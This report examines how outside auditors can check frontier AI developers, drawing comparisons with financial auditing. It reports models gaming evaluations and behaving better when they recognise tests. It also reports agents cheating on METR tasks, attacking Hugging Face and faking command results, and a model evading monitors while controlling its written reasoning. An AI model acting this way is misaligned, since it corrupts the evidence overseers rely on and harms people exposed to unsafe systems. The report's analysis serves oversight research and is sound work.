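Around the end of September, WFAE reported that no law required AI developers to have the kind of third-party evaluations some critics wanted. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, argued that such a law should also specify how extensive the evaluations must be. Otherwise, he said, companies "have all the bargaining power".

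On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The Accord is voluntary, so an evaluator cannot use it to force a company to let it in or show it a document. OpenAI presents its November agreements as support for its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If OpenAI is right, a company can partly keep its promise through short engagements and lists of approved staff.

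The European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers use third-party evaluators but doesn't require it, WFAE reports. However, Article 92 of the Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf, and request access to the model, including its source code. These experts would have a right of access closer to a financial auditor's, but only if the Commission decided to carry out an evaluation.

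California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it doesn't give those third parties a right to see anything. The law also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, though Goyal and colleagues point out that the definition is narrow. It centres on death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, and the Hugging Face break-in did not trigger the duty to report. Proposed federal legislation would require audits of frontier AI companies.

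Governments can also investigate after something has gone wrong. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, has opened an inquiry into several AI developers. Courts can order a company to produce documents that it would not offer an evaluator. But this process is slow and usually begins after the harm that an audit is meant to help prevent.

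### Why findings about financial auditors may not apply

Korean auditors spent more hours on clients with less readable reports, and the clients paid for the extra time. An evaluator on a fixed schedule can't add hours. Suppose a developer has 100 files on a safety question, and an evaluator with ten days can normally read 10 a day. If the files are so confusing that each takes twice as long, the evaluator can read only 50 and is more likely to miss something, which makes the evaluation less reliable for its readers. A developer with something to hide might therefore gain more from confusing records than a financial audit client would.

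Financial auditors also have more leverage. A listed company needs an audit every year, and a new auditor can make the same legal demands as the old one. An AI developer that dislikes an evaluator's demands can choose another evaluator, narrow the questions or, where nothing requires an outside evaluation, go without one. Evaluators who expect this may ask for less from the start, and outsiders will not know what they would otherwise have requested.

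Accounting rules tell companies what to report, so a manufacturer's auditor doesn't have to negotiate over whether debts belong in the accounts. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies, by contrast, don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might undermine human control. Without such standards, the choice of questions can largely determine the result. Apollo could confirm every claim about one training run without learning much about the company's other models.

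The accounting studies would also be hard to repeat with AI developers. Researchers can compare thousands of audit fees because companies publish them, but evaluators' contracts are mostly private. Even if all the terms were public, developers wouldn't grant access at random. A careful developer might offer more because it has little to hide, while one under pressure after an incident might also open its records. Deep access could then appear to cause good results in the first case and bad results in the second.

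Findings about what financial auditors learn from experience are more likely to apply to AI evaluators, because they don't depend on legal rights. Financial auditors needed the most extra time in their first year with a client, and those who knew the industry coped better with difficult reports. Evaluators probably also need time to learn how a developer names its tests, stores its logs and makes decisions. Transluce has six weeks, so it may have to leave soon after learning this. OpenAI and Transluce plan about eight more weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions.

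## When test results depend on how the model responds to being tested

More weeks at OpenAI would help Transluce learn how the company runs its tests, but a model may still behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. A financial auditor doesn't have this problem with a ledger, because although a company's directors can falsify the entries, the entries don't change when the auditor reads them.

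### The model as auditee

Legally, the developer is the auditee. A model has no legal duties, can't sign a written representation, and faces no penalty for a false answer. It is an auditee only in the sense that its behavior during testing is the evidence, and being tested may change that behavior.

A model being tested is more like an employee counting stock than a ledger, because the employee may count more carefully while an auditor watches. Unlike a model, though, the employee can lose their job for lying about the count. An auditor can ask a model whether it recognised a test, but the answer comes from the system being tested, so it is not independent evidence.

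A financial auditor mainly has to close the gap between itself and the company. With an AI developer, there are three relations to consider:

- **Model and developer.** The developer can copy the model's weights, but can't work out from billions of numbers how the model will behave in every situation.
- **Developer and auditor.** The developer knows about tests, incidents and decisions that the auditor may never see.
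- **Model and auditor.** The auditor sees how the model behaves in tests and has to infer how it will behave elsewhere.

Even a fully candid developer can tell an auditor only what it knows itself. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) gives an example. The company uses "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about how someone will score or oversee a task, rather than about the task itself. In a test that pressures a model to falsify records, a version of OpenAI's o3 from before its safety training showed metagaming in 54.9 per cent of samples and misbehaved in 95.2 per cent. The released version showed metagaming in 2.7 per cent and misbehaved in 0.7 per cent.

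OpenAI thinks o3 may have learned to behave well for the right reasons, or may have learned to leave its metagaming out of its written reasoning. OpenAI was still working on a way to tell which, so even an auditor who read every document at the company would not have found the answer.

Accounting rules treat evidence that a company withholds as a scope limitation, and the result of a pending lawsuit as something nobody can know yet. The reason for o3's improvement is neither, because nobody is withholding it and it may already exist in the model's weights, where better methods could perhaps find it.

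### METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 show how much a result can depend on the model's behaviour. METR wanted to measure the model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the model can complete half the time.

METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same testing software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored such attempts:

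| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given; far outside the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

A model's measured success rate depends on how the tester counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure and 80 per cent if it counts as success. If the tester leaves out the five tasks with cheating, the rate is 60 per cent, because the model solved three of the remaining five.

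METR doesn't consider any of its three figures robust. The 11.3-hour estimate counts every task on which the model cheated as a failure, although the model might have solved some of them honestly. The 270-hour estimate gives the model credit for finding flaws in the test, which may take skill but isn't the skill METR set out to measure.

Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The top of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. The estimate would also be too high if the model cheated mainly on tasks it couldn't do, because the remaining tasks would then be the easier ones.

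METR also has to detect cheating before it can decide how to score it, and any cheating it misses counts as an honest success in all three estimates. METR believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so changing the wording could change the estimates even if the model's ability stayed the same. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 pounds for the same person in boots.

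A financial auditor can often narrow a wide estimate by testing more items. Adding more long tasks would have replaced some of METR's lost data, but METR would still have had to decide what cheating implies about a model's ability.

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but the model's behavior had spoiled METR's own measurement, so METR had to rely more on figures from the company it was checking.

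### How often models recognise a test

METR could see much of the cheating in its transcripts. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is harder to deal with because the model may simply respond by behaving well.

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a study of how o3 responds to being tested. As OpenAI later summarised it, the model sometimes wrote remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment", and recognising a test influenced how often it misbehaved. The researchers traced the remarks to a phase of reinforcement learning meant to improve the model's capabilities, before any safety training. During that phase, the share of alignment tests in which o3 expressed awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although the training included no alignment tests. The share stayed at zero in capability tests.

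Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase in metagaming. In the test about falsifying records, metagaming rose steadily during the same phase while the length of the model's reasoning hardly changed.

Another experiment suggests that incentives affect how much the model reasons about being evaluated. OpenAI told the model that it was in an evaluation and that scoring above a certain level would stop its release. In a second version, OpenAI told it that scoring below that level would stop its release. Reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly over training only in the first version, where the model had a reason to do badly.

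Newer models also often express awareness of being tested. According to OpenAI, Apollo found this in 41.1 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's samples and 27.7 per cent of GPT-5.5's, both at a high reasoning setting. At the maximum setting, Astra's figure was 50.6 per cent.

These figures don't form a clear trend. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that Apollo found awareness in 16 per cent of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol and 43 per cent of those from a version of GPT-5.5. The second figure is much higher than the 27.7 per cent in the Astra card, perhaps because Apollo used a different version, different tests or a different reasoning setting. If a reader mixed the two sources, awareness could appear to rise or fall depending on which figures they chose.

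Researchers can also ask a model directly whether a transcript came from a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked models this about each one. Because models respond differently to different wordings, the researchers selected up to five questions for each model from a list of 20, using the combination that worked best on a fifth of the transcripts. If a model answered "evaluation" to four of its five questions, the transcript scored 0.8.

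The 12 models had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models in the study each did better than their predecessors.

Li and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound on awareness, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. Counting how often a model's reasoning mentions being tested gives a lower bound, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The true figure for an ordinary test probably lies between the two bounds, and the range is wide.

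The wording of the question can also change the answer. On tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of economically valuable work, GPT-5.4 classified at most 5 per cent of transcripts as evaluations when asked about the motive behind the task, but more than 89 per cent of the same transcripts when asked where the task came from. Both answers are defensible because a test can contain a realistic piece of work, so there may be no single answer to whether a model knew it was being tested.

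### How awareness distorts a result

Suppose a model does something harmful in 2 per cent of the tasks it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of 1,000 tests, the auditor will see about 10 harmful actions, a rate of 1 per cent. If it recognises 95 per cent of them, the auditor will see about one, a rate of 0.1 per cent. Running 10,000 tests would make the auditor's estimate more precise, but it would still be well below the 2 per cent rate for tasks the model takes to be real.

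Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is, because the model may act recklessly when it thinks nothing is real. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet use more explicitly.

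Astra's reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated, sometimes correctly. If it attacked only when it had correctly recognised a simulation, the 60 cases would be much weaker evidence about its real-world behaviour. But in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them. The Institute was still investigating how far this belief influenced Astra's actions.

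An auditor can check whether a result depends on cases where a model expressed awareness of being tested by leaving those cases out. In OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6 per cent of cases, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model's reasoning showed signs of awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, compared with 53 per cent fewer in the full set. Expressed awareness therefore doesn't explain Astra's better result, but awareness that didn't appear in the models' reasoning still could.

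### What a chain of thought can show

The chain of thought is often the best evidence of why a model did something. For example, an agent's written reasoning may show what it was looking for when it opened a file, while a command log shows only that it opened the file. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could reconstruct July's attack on Hugging Face.

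According to Li and colleagues, earlier research found that models without a reasoning step expressed awareness of being tested in under 1 per cent of cases, but did not obviously behave as if they were unaware. A model's failure to mention a test is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't recognised one.

The language can also be hard to follow. During training, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be overseeing or scoring it. OpenAI's researchers found these terms only after a lot of manual reading. An auditor who searched the same transcripts for "test" or "evaluation" would have missed them.

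Even when a model discusses a test openly, its motive may remain unclear. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) looked for signs of reward-seeking, meaning that a model chose actions because they would score well. Late in training, the model reasoned about the evaluation at such length that its final action was hard to attribute to any one consideration. Signs of reward-seeking in its written reasoning changed little, while a method that didn't rely on written reasoning indicated that reward-seeking had increased.

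Comparisons between models have a similar problem. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reasoning training. On average, the trained models exploited flaws in their tasks more often in all but one evaluation. But it was hard to tell whether they also thought more about doing so or only wrote down thoughts that the earlier models didn't express.

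### Less evidence from GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI measures how useful a chain of thought is by having a second model read it and answer questions about what the first model did. In one kind of test, researchers add a hint to a problem and check whether the second model can tell that the hint changed the answer. OpenAI reports that the second model did worse with Astra's chains of thought than with GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths of reasoning.

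Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought, more of which were empty or nearly empty. An auditor loses evidence when a company's board minutes shrink from ten pages to one paragraph, even if the company has done nothing wrong.

In a few tests, the problem remained even when Astra wrote at length. In one set of health questions, adding a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning often gave a medical justification that seemed independent of the opinion. Its final answers, however, acknowledged the opinion's influence more often than Sol's did. An auditor who read only the chain of thought would have missed the evidence in the final answers.

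Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning much better than earlier models. OpenAI tested this by giving models instructions such as "reason only in lowercase letters". When the chain of thought was about 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), Astra followed the instructions 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. Auditors have less reason to trust a model's reasoning if the model can control it, though this result doesn't show that Astra disguises its reasoning in ordinary use. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when instructed to.

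Astra can also do more without written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's results suggest the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. Monitors that saw everything generally did worse with Astra than with Sol. Monitors that saw only the model's actions did better, though OpenAI attributes part of that gain to flaws in the tests.

OpenAI doesn't know why Astra's control over its reasoning has increased. It is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought by grading it, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture did not cause the increase. In its safety overview, the company concludes that auditors need techniques that don't rely on the chain of thought alone.

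METR had considered a similar problem before Astra's release. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's overt misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had caught and reported it. METR wrote that if later models misbehaved much less, it might become more concerned that they had learned to avoid detection.

Astra did misbehave much less. The simplest explanation is that its training worked, and some of the improvement appeared in tests that OpenAI built after training ended. But its chain of thought also reveals less, so part of the improvement may be only apparent. METR thinks traditional pre-release tests cannot settle such a question, because answering it requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

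### Training patterns or intent

A model described as "cheating" or showing "awareness" may not be planning or intending anything. It could have learned that certain kinds of text usually come before certain rewards, and be responding to that text. OpenAI's study of o3 offers some support for this view. The researchers found no sign of a malicious persona in the model, and they think reasoning about how a task will be scored is useful in so many situations that training may favour it without anyone wanting it to.

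But a simple habit doesn't easily explain all of o3's behaviour. In the experiment where a high score would stop the model's release, its reasoning about the evaluation depended on which result had that consequence. The released version also misbehaved in 10.8 per cent of samples in this test, up from 1.7 per cent before safety training. OpenAI thinks the consequences for the model's release or capabilities were at least part of the reason.

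Test results alone can be a poor guide to how a model will behave in use, whether or not it is deliberately behaving well for the test. Two models might pass every safety test for different reasons. One has picked up a habit of caution that neatly worded problems trigger, while the other detects that it is being tested and behaves well so that the developer will release it. Both may behave worse when a hurried engineer sends them a messy request, and the auditor has to predict how they will behave then.

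Intent still matters for what the auditor does next. Financial auditors treat fraud as more serious than an error of the same size, because a manager who lied about one item may have lied about others. If a model behaves differently in tests out of habit, new tests with rougher wording would probably expose it. A model that does so deliberately could recognise those tests too, so the auditor would need evidence that doesn't depend on how the model behaves in tests.

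### Making tests more realistic

The simplest remedy is to make tests harder to recognise, which is why OpenAI built its coding simulation from real tasks. To check its realism, the company showed GPT-5.6 Sol a real continuation of a conversation and one simulated by Astra, and asked which was real. Sol chose the simulated one 42.6 per cent of the time, close to, but below, the 50 per cent expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

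The models under test may have noticed the difference as well. Signs of test awareness appeared in 9.6 per cent of Astra's simulated conversations and 0.76 per cent of the original ones. OpenAI gives this comparison less weight because the original conversations came from several different models.

Li and colleagues suggest another reason why such simulations are hard to perfect. They replaced up to nine messages at the end of real conversations with new ones from another model. The original model's identity still accounted for 8.4 to 11.3 per cent of the variation in how test-like the conversations seemed, and this share did not steadily decline as they replaced more messages. Traces of the original model apparently remain in the earlier part of a conversation.

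Live internet access would make a test more convincing but also more dangerous. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI's simulation avoids this danger by having another model imitate the tools, but the imitation contains mistakes that a capable model may notice. The simulation also replaces only the final turn of each conversation, so it would miss misconduct that builds up over many turns.

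Li and colleagues recommend that developers report how recognisable each test is as a test, alongside its results. Readers would then know which results to rely on less, much as they do when a financial audit discloses a scope limitation, but the results themselves would not be corrected.

### Examining records of actual use

Records of actual use avoid most of the problem, because models seldom treat ordinary work as a test. When people at OpenAI reviewed suspected cases of metagaming, they confirmed it in about 0.01 per cent of a sample of internal coding conversations and about 0.03 per cent of responses in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. (The rates aren't comparable with each other, because the samples came from different models.)

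Serious misconduct is also rare, so an auditor needs many records to find it. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra received one serious flag for roughly every 1,600 tasks. If actual use had the same rate, an auditor who read 500 records at random would have about a 73 per cent chance of finding nothing. The auditor would need about 4,800 records for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one case. In practice, an AI system would have to do much of the reading, which creates other difficulties.

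Records of public use also become available only after release, too late to inform the release decision. Records of a developer's internal use are available sooner, but employees may give the model different tasks than customers do. Neither kind of record can reveal a dangerous ability that nobody has asked the model to use.

Auditors can read only what someone recorded. OpenAI describes a model that, while handling sensitive data, concludes that the company is less likely to log its actions. If the model behaves well only when it expects monitoring, its misconduct will happen where there are no records. An auditor should therefore find out which uses the developer doesn't log, and whether the model can recognize them.

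### Looking inside the model

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) argues that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, increasingly affects black-box tests for behaviour such as deception. With white-box access, an auditor can look for this recognition in the model's activations, whether or not the model mentions it.

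Access to a model's internals also allows auditors to run an experiment they couldn't run with transcripts alone. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers found activation patterns linked to awareness of being tested, then strengthened or suppressed them and saw safety-related behaviour change. An auditor could run the same safety test twice, once normally and once with the pattern suppressed. If the model behaves well the first time and badly the second, its good result probably depended on recognising the test.

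Suppressing the model's internal pattern for evaluation awareness and rerunning the test is the most direct remedy for the auditor's problem, but the method is still immature. Suppressing a pattern may also disrupt something unrelated, so bad behaviour in the second run isn't conclusive. Good behaviour in both runs could mean that the auditor suppressed the wrong pattern. Goyal and colleagues built lie detectors to catch kinds of lies missing from the detectors' training data, and deeper access to the model did not always help. A detector of evaluation awareness could have the same weakness.

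The developer also has to allow the inspection, and even a completely honest developer might not know that its model behaves differently in tests. An audit at the highest AI Assurance Level proposed by Brundage and colleagues would rule out significant deception by the company, but the model could still behave this way.

A developer can also weaken these methods by using them in training. If it penalises a model whenever a detector finds signs of metagaming, the model may stop metagaming, or it may only stop showing the signs. OpenAI warns that this can happen whether the detector reads the model's written reasoning or its activations. Auditors should therefore ask whether the developer has trained its model against the detectors they plan to use, and keep some detectors of their own that the developer has never seen.

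## When AI systems write and read the audit record

Misconduct by AI models can be so rare that an auditor has to examine thousands of records to find one case. AI systems can read that many, but they also write many of the records and much of the software that produces them.

Suppose a developer reports that its new model refused 98 per cent of dangerous requests in a test. One AI system may have written the program that ran the test, another may have graded the answers, and a third may have summarised the grades for the system card. The auditor may then use a fourth to check the summary. A mistake at any of these steps could change the 98 per cent, and all four systems could be copies of the same model.

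The table traces evidence from the code that produces it to the auditor's review. Most of the examples come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which gives the company's own figures, and from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the report on the July attack on Hugging Face.

| Step | What an AI system may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
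| Code | Write the product, its tests and its monitoring software | Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic was merging in May 2026, by the company's own count |
| Log | Change what the log records | Agents faked the results of commands in at least 96 of the Hugging Face transcripts |
| Grade | Decide whether an answer or a task succeeded | A Claude model judges whether Claude's coding sessions succeeded |
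| Summary | Condense results for the public or the auditor | Brundage and colleagues propose AI summaries of material too sensitive to share |
| Auditor's review | Search the records and choose what people read | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol searched about 1,300 transcripts for METR |

### Code and grades from the same model

Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's code before the company released its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity, but someone still has to check them. If reviewers read only as much as they did in 2024, they would cover an eighth of the new code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint at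 the company.

A financial auditor can ask the clerk who made an entry to explain it, but an engineer who told Claude to write a safety test may not know how the test handles an unusual answer. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." That is one person's remark, but if many engineers feel the same, auditors will learn less from interviewing staff. Giving auditors more access wouldn't help, because the company would have lost the knowledge too.

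Anthropic also uses Claude to review proposed code changes before they take effect. The company looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its public website, and found that this review would have caught about a third of them. Anthropic's engineers had missed those bugs, so the automated review is useful. But engineers also wrote that code, whereas Claude writes most of the new code. Claude may be worse at noticing its own mistakes than people's, in which case it would catch fewer than a third of similar bugs in future.

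Claude also grades Claude's work. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76 per cent of its most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude judge counts a session as successful if Claude clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. But users don't correct mistakes they don't notice, so the judge could count a session with a hidden bug as a success. To catch such bugs, an auditor would have to find out what happened to the code afterwards.

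In another test, Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. It chose Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51 per cent of the time and the later Claude Mythos Preview's 64 per cent of the time. Anthropic points out that it picked moments when the researcher's choice could have been better, so the test doesn't compare the judgement of models and people in general.

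The judge may also favour other Claude models. If it wrongly gave Claude one in ten of the cases that the researcher should have won, the correct figures would be about 46 per cent for Opus 4.5 and 60 per cent for Mythos Preview. Claude's improvement would be about the same, but Opus 4.5 would have done worse than the researchers instead of slightly better. An auditor could test for this by having people, or another company's model, judge some of the same cases without knowing which suggestion came from Claude.

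### How METR's team read the Hugging Face transcripts

METR's team had six days at OpenAI to review about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the average was 2 million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours for each transcript and about 65 years of full-time work to read them all.

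The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents searched the full set of transcripts for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or tampering with records. They rated what they found from 1 to 5, and other agents wrote reports on the results. The researchers then read selected passages themselves. METR estimates that the work used about $400,000 of computing credit, which OpenAI provided free. That is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimated for the full cost of an audit at the lowest assurance level.

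The AI agents let the researchers answer questions they couldn't have answered by reading a few dozen transcripts. For example, the researchers found through one of the 12 searches that about 700 agents joined the attack. METR thinks a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available.

The analysis agents also made mistakes, some of which the researchers didn't notice for some time:

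- One left out a large amount of data when it made a draft chart.
- Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist.
- An early search for deception missed the faked results of commands. A later search for tampering found them in 96 transcripts but overlooked several other cases.
- A classifier could not reliably distinguish messages about altering transcripts from messages about tricking the test's scoring system, so the researchers combined the two categories.

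Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote that the agents' outputs were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, and expects there are other errors it hasn't found.

The analysis agents also produced well over a thousand pages, and the researchers did not have time to read much of the output from several of the searches. One of these searches covered agents' attempts to evade security checks, and for that topic the report relies on examples from an earlier, smaller set of transcripts. An auditor who says that an AI system searched every record should therefore also say how much of the output a person read.

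### When reviewers make the same mistakes

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models that attacked Hugging Face. It accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents involved, and an internal OpenAI research model accounted for nearly all the rest. METR was therefore using GPT-5.6 Sol to examine the conduct of another OpenAI model, and sometimes that of other copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The researchers found that GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made the code look harmless. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers had another analysis agent review the case, and it suggested that the first account may have overstated the problem, partly because the other attacking agents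 had approved the submission.

METR also couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled the researchers. They noticed no specific case of lying, but were not confident they would have detected one.

A second reviewer is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a set of records contains 1,000 problems and two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of them. If their errors are independent, the second reviewer will catch about 90 of the 100 problems the first one missed, leaving about 10, or 1 per cent of the total. If both reviewers miss the same 100 problems, the second adds nothing and 10 per cent remain.

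Two copies of a model could fall somewhere in between. Say that the model never notices 50 of the 1,000 problems, and each copy misses another 50 at random. Two copies together will miss those 50 and about 3 others. A third copy reduces the total to just over 50, but more copies cannot bring it below 50. An auditor might be reassured that three copies agreed, even though all three had missed the same 50 problems.

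METR's experience fits the idea that related models share errors or judge one another leniently, but it doesn't measure either effect. The analysis used OpenAI's models, so it can't show whether another company's model would have described the malicious code more accurately. Perhaps any model tends to adopt an agent's point of view after reading a very long record of its reasoning. Models from different companies may also share some blind spots, since they learn from much of the same public text.

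### AI summaries as a form of access

An auditor may want to know whether anyone at a developer warned that a safety test was unreliable. The answer could be in staff messages that the company won't show to outsiders. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI systems could summarise or analyse information that is too sensitive to share directly. An AI system could search all the messages on the company's own computers and give the auditor a list of warnings, leaving out names, trade secrets and legal advice. The auditor might then learn of a warning it would not have known to ask about.

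But a summary can leave out details that an auditor needs to judge the evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the discussion of AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected, among other things, to Anthropic's use of summaries to present evidence. It also thought that a survey about the use of Anthropic's model provided little information about the overall level of risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and how it framed its questions. An auditor who saw only a one-line summary of the survey couldn't have found those faults.

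If the developer chooses the AI system and writes its instructions, the auditor has to test the summary as it would anything else the company produces. It can do this without reading every message. For example, it could add 20 invented warnings to the copy of the messages that the system will search. If only 15 appear in the summary, the system probably misses about a quarter of similar warnings. A member of the audit team could also compare part of the summary with the original messages at the company's offices.

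### How managers react to AI-generated evidence

Auditors also have to persuade the company that their findings are right. Godewatta, Phang and colleagues (2025), in the working paper *The Impact of AI-Generated Audit Evidence on Auditor-Client Negotiations*, tested whether managers respond differently when the evidence comes from AI. In their experiment, 100 financial executives from listed US companies played the chief financial officer of a fictional energy company whose auditor wanted an $8 million adjustment to the value of its patents.

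Some participants read that the audit firm's AI system had valued the patents, while others read that its human specialists had. The evidence was otherwise identical. Earlier talks with the auditor had led some participants to expect an adjustment of $7 million to $9 million, and others to expect $3 million to $5 million. All participants then stated their opening offer, the adjustment they hoped to agree on and the largest adjustment they would accept. The table gives the averages.

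| Expected adjustment | Source of evidence | Opening offer | Goal | Most they would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7–9 million | AI system | $4.9 million | $6.1 million | $6.7 million |
| $7–9 million | Human specialists | $3.3 million | $4.5 million | $5.8 million |
| $3–5 million | AI system | $3.7 million | $4.5 million | $5.2 million |
| $3–5 million | Human specialists | $4.3 million | $5.2 million | $6.0 million |

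Managers conceded more to the AI system when the adjustment was in the range they expected, but more to the human specialists when it was larger. With the larger adjustment, they also rated the AI evidence as less credible (6.0 out of 10, compared with 7.8 for the specialists).

The evidence for the second result is weaker. Godewatta and colleagues used a statistical test that looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. Even so, only the difference in the most that managers would accept met the usual 5 per cent standard. Each group had about 25 people, and 27 of the 100 participants later answered wrongly when asked whether the evidence had come from AI or from specialists, though the results were similar without them. The experiment also measured managers' plans before a negotiation, so it can't show what the two sides would have agreed or whether the auditor understood the patents.

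Auditors may also give less weight to evidence from AI systems. Godewatta and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Commerford and colleagues, in which auditors proposed smaller adjustments to management's estimates when contradictory evidence came from an AI system instead of a human specialist.

AI developers may react differently from most financial executives because they know much more about AI. But they would still have good reason to question a surprising finding that rested only on an AI system's analysis, given the errors METR acknowledged. An auditor whose AI system finds something serious should have a person check the original records before presenting the finding to the company.

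### Checking what AI systems write and read

People should check a random sample of the records that an AI reader marks as harmless, as well as those it flags. Checking only the flagged records would reveal false alarms but not the problems the AI reader missed. If the AI reader marks 10,000 records as harmless and a person finds nothing wrong in a random 300 of them, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that at most about 100 of the 10,000 contain a problem that a person would notice.

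METR's researchers read some random passages, but their agents selected most of what they read. They also found spot checks difficult because messages and pieces of reasoning were often hard to understand out of context. A person may therefore need to read a few records at length instead of many short extracts.

Auditors can also plant known errors and count how many the AI reader finds. Giving two models the same planted errors shows whether they miss the same ones. If each model misses 10 of 100 errors, and 8 of those are the same, using both models still leaves 8 per cent undetected. If their misses were independent, the expected figure would be 1 per cent.

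METR used a similar method to check its timeline of the attack. The transcripts didn't record when each action happened, so a program written by an AI agent estimated the times from moments when an attacking agent had looked up the time. To test the program, the researchers hid known times and compared them with its estimates. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was about 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. METR warns that the test mainly covered parts of the transcripts with many known times, where estimates are easiest. Planted errors have a similar weakness, because an auditor can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of.

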